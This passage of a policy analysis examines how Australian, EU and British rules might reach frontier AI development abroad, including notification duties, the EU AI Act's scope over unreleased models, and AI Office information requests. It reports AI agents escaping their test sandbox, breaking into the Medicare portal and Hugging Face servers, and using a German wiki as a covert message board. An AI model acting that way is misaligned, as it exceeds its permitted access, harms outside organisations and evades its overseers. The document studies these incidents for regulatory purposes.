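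Much depends on whether "operate" covers any company with Australian customers or only those with an office or data centre in the country. The bill will also have to settle whether independent evaluation by the government's AI Safety Institute extends to models that a company never releases. Evaluation limited to released models would not have covered the internal agent that entered the Medicare portal.

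### What a duty to notify would have changed

The duty to notify would have made a difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to email Services Australia. If the law had required OpenAI to give notice within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived 26 days sooner.

The law would not have made a difference in the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not noticed the incident and so had nothing to report. To shorten that period, a government has to require companies to monitor for incidents as well as report them honestly. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

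A combined duty to monitor and notify would in practice cover all of a developer's runs. OpenAI did not know in advance that an agent researching medical spending would break into an Australian server, so it would have had to monitor every run, which would also have benefited owners of servers in Brazil or Japan. Vogel's carmakers built one clean car for every market because two production lines cost more. A developer has an even stronger reason to monitor every run, because it cannot tell in advance which ones will affect Australia.

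The possible "failure to prevent" offence is another way the law could cover production. It would apply where a company develops a model that engages in harmful conduct and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The main obstacle to charging a developer with hacking is proving that it intended an attack, and this offence would not require that proof. As the review describes it, the offence depends on who developed the model, so on paper it could apply to a company that sells nothing in Australia. Collecting a fine from such a company, or bringing its executives to trial, would be much harder.

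The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. OpenAI itself will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the breach would have been illegal under the new rules.

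### Why Australia acted

Ministers gave the breach as their reason. Albanese called it "completely unacceptable" and said it could not be allowed to happen again, though he conceded that its direct effects were minor. The rules' focus on misaligned behaviour also fits this explanation. So does the way their scope widened between September and November, from training in Australia to any frontier company that wants to operate there. The government would have had no reason to widen them if it were worried only about electricity and water.

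Other factors explain part of the response. The bill, the Office of AI and the 2027 timetable all date from July, and some form of incident reporting was under consideration before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. At the November press conference, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke spoke about a different danger, saying AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. That harm comes mostly from attackers using AI. The breach was also politically useful to a government that already wanted to be seen as a world leader in regulating technology companies.

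Australia would probably have pursued an AI law without the breach, but the breach probably made the law focus more on AI development abroad. It is hard to be more precise without the unpublished findings and a draft of the bill.

Australia also appears reluctant to keep out the companies building the most advanced AI, so a threat to exclude them would not be very believable. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the main lesson was to work closely with these companies, and that Australia could not run away from the technology.

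Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, suggested another source of influence. She welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. That would mean attracting training to Australia, which she thought copyright rules were discouraging. Her point partly supports the classic argument, since a country that only buys the finished model, unlike one that hosts training, cannot send inspectors to the data centre. But hosting training would give Australia authority only over the work that companies chose to do there, and they could do their riskiest training elsewhere.

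### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union already had process standards for frontier AI when the incidents happened. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The extra duties in Article 55 require providers to evaluate the model, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development as well as its sale or use. Providers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The security duty covers theft of the model's weights, even though a European customer could not tell from the product whether the company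 had complied.

European legislators made access to their market depend on how foreigners develop AI two years before any AI agent broke into Hugging Face. They acted because they expected harm and wanted common rules across the Union, not because a breach had occurred. This counts against the classic claim that importers have no reason to regulate production. The events of 2026 can explain how the Commission has used these rules, but not why they exist.

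### Whether the Act reaches a model never sold in Europe

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Whether the Act applies to such a model depends on the meaning of "placing on the market", a phrase from European product law. A company of any nationality places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, as with ChatGPT's free version or a free download from a business.

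The simplest argument that the Act does not cover the research model is that OpenAI never supplied it to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market, and models built solely for scientific research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach.

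The argument that the Act covers internal use begins with Recital 97, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act's articles. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply to some internal use. A model that writes much of the code for ChatGPT might be essential to a service, and one that breaks into a server holding people's accounts might affect their rights.

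The same recital also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act defines "putting into service" to include first use by the provider itself in the Union. If OpenAI's employees in Dublin used an internal coding agent, the company could therefore be said to have placed the underlying model on the market. That reasoning would not cover a test that only its American staff ran.

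Article 2's exemption for testing also does not cover tests "in real world conditions". Having an agent research medical spending on the live internet is closer to such a test than having one solve hacking problems in a sandbox. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition would be hard to apply to an agent that escaped its sandbox, because the sandbox was meant to keep the test out of the real world.

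Finally, some duties can arise before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may happen during training. Sceptics can answer that this gives regulators early warning of models intended for the market but does not address models that will never be placed on it.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote Apollo Research's paper on internal deployment, offers four readings of the Act's scope that would cover models used internally, and tests them against the research exemptions. Kwon and Casper treat the ambiguity about scope as a problem in itself, because it is one of the gaps that can let internal models escape oversight in both Europe and the United States.

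| Situation | Do the Act's duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| A model supplied in the Union causes harm in use | Yes |
| A model supplied in the Union poses systemic risks that come from its development | Yes |
| An unreleased model helps to build or run a product sold in the Union | Disputed, with some support in Recital 97 |
| An unreleased model causes harm during a test abroad | Probably not |
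| The developer supplies nothing in the Union and uses no model there | Almost certainly not |

For a model that a company only tests, the argument against coverage seems stronger, because the exemption is in the Act's articles, while most of the case for coverage rests on a recital. But exempting these models would be awkward, because the models tested with the fewest safeguards would face the fewest duties, and a company could avoid regulation of its most capable model by not releasing it. Covering them would also be awkward, because European law would then govern nearly every experiment that a company with European customers runs in California.

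The Hugging Face case may be less clear-cut because OpenAI was testing several models. If any of them was a version of a model already available in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not apply.

### OpenAI's reports to Brussels

OpenAI has reported at least two of its incidents to the Commission. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, according to Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They conclude that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI later filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board.

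Neither report settles whether the Act covers unreleased models, because a company may report an incident either because it must or because reporting is easier than a dispute with the regulator. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has said publicly which obligation the wiki report was meant to satisfy.

OpenAI has also signed the Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Vandalism of a little-used wiki fits neither category well, so no clear deadline applied. Because the Commission has not said when it received the report, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay".

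Europe's reporting rule would therefore have the same weakness as a bare duty to notify in Australia. Both would work only for incidents that companies notice and decide are serious, whereas outside researchers brought the wiki incident to light.

### The AI Office's information requests

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early October it had sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Office asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

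Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews reported that they include OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commission is investigating both because their agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

The date of the requests is weak evidence that the incidents caused them. The Act had set 2 August as the start of enforcement long before the incidents, and a new regulator would probably have started by questioning the largest companies anyway. The content of the requests is better evidence, because the regulator asked specifically whether a model can break out of its test environment, which is what went wrong in July.

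The question about containment also shows that the Office is prepared to ask about production. The Office may be able to do so even if the Act's duties do not cover the research model, because OpenAI has other models on the European market and must answer questions about how it manages their risks. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. A company could refuse to answer on the ground that testing is exempt, but it would risk a court case about the limits of the Act and might lose.

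Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros could be fined up to 1.2 billion. The Commission may also ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but this would affect a model that Europeans were using, not the internal one that had caused the harm. The Commission had announced no enforcement step against OpenAI by the time of the wiki report in September, and the October requests were for information and did not order any change in how a company tests its models.

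### Britain's proposal for an international agreement

Britain is seeking an agreement before writing rules for access to its market. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham's office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

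Burnham's main fear is about what happens while AI is being developed. The prime minister warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. This would happen inside a developer, perhaps long before anyone in Britain could use the resulting model, so keeping that model off the British market would do little to help.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, because it includes the United States and China as well as Australia and the European Union. An agreement could bind the producing countries directly, and no importer would have to risk losing access to models by acting first. But each country can decline to sign, or sign and do little, and Britain has proposed no penalty for either, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

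Britain's own AI legislation may have to wait. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Delaying domestic rules would leave Britain with less to offer or threaten in negotiations.

### Whether any developer changed its methods

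OpenAI has changed how it works since the summer and has told foreign governments about the changes. On about 5 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* presents the measures as an effort to win back the confidence of Australian officials and consumers.

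OpenAI had many other reasons to make such changes, including pressure from American officials after the Hugging Face breach. It had also found the Medicare incident in a search of past runs, a month before Australia could have asked for anything. Australia may well have learned of its own breach only because a worse one in the United States prompted that search.

Foreign pressure is a more plausible cause of changes in what OpenAI discloses. When the company confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. It filed its report in Brussels, where it had a legal duty to report serious incidents and, since August, faced possible fines. After the November announcement, it said it would work with the Australian government on the legislation. But OpenAI promised the framework five days before the email to Services Australia, so Australian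 pressure cannot explain that promise. Press coverage may explain it just as well as European law does.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is no better evidence of foreign influence. The company attributed the delay to its own judgement about security and alignment, and Amodei's essay called for American legislation. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a training run, tightened the security of its weights or redesigned a test because Australia or the European Union demanded it.

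It is early to expect one, because Australia has no law yet and the AI Office had held its powers for about four months by the start of December. A fairer test will come when Australia publishes its bill, or when the AI Office orders a company to change how it contains a model that isn't for sale in Europe.
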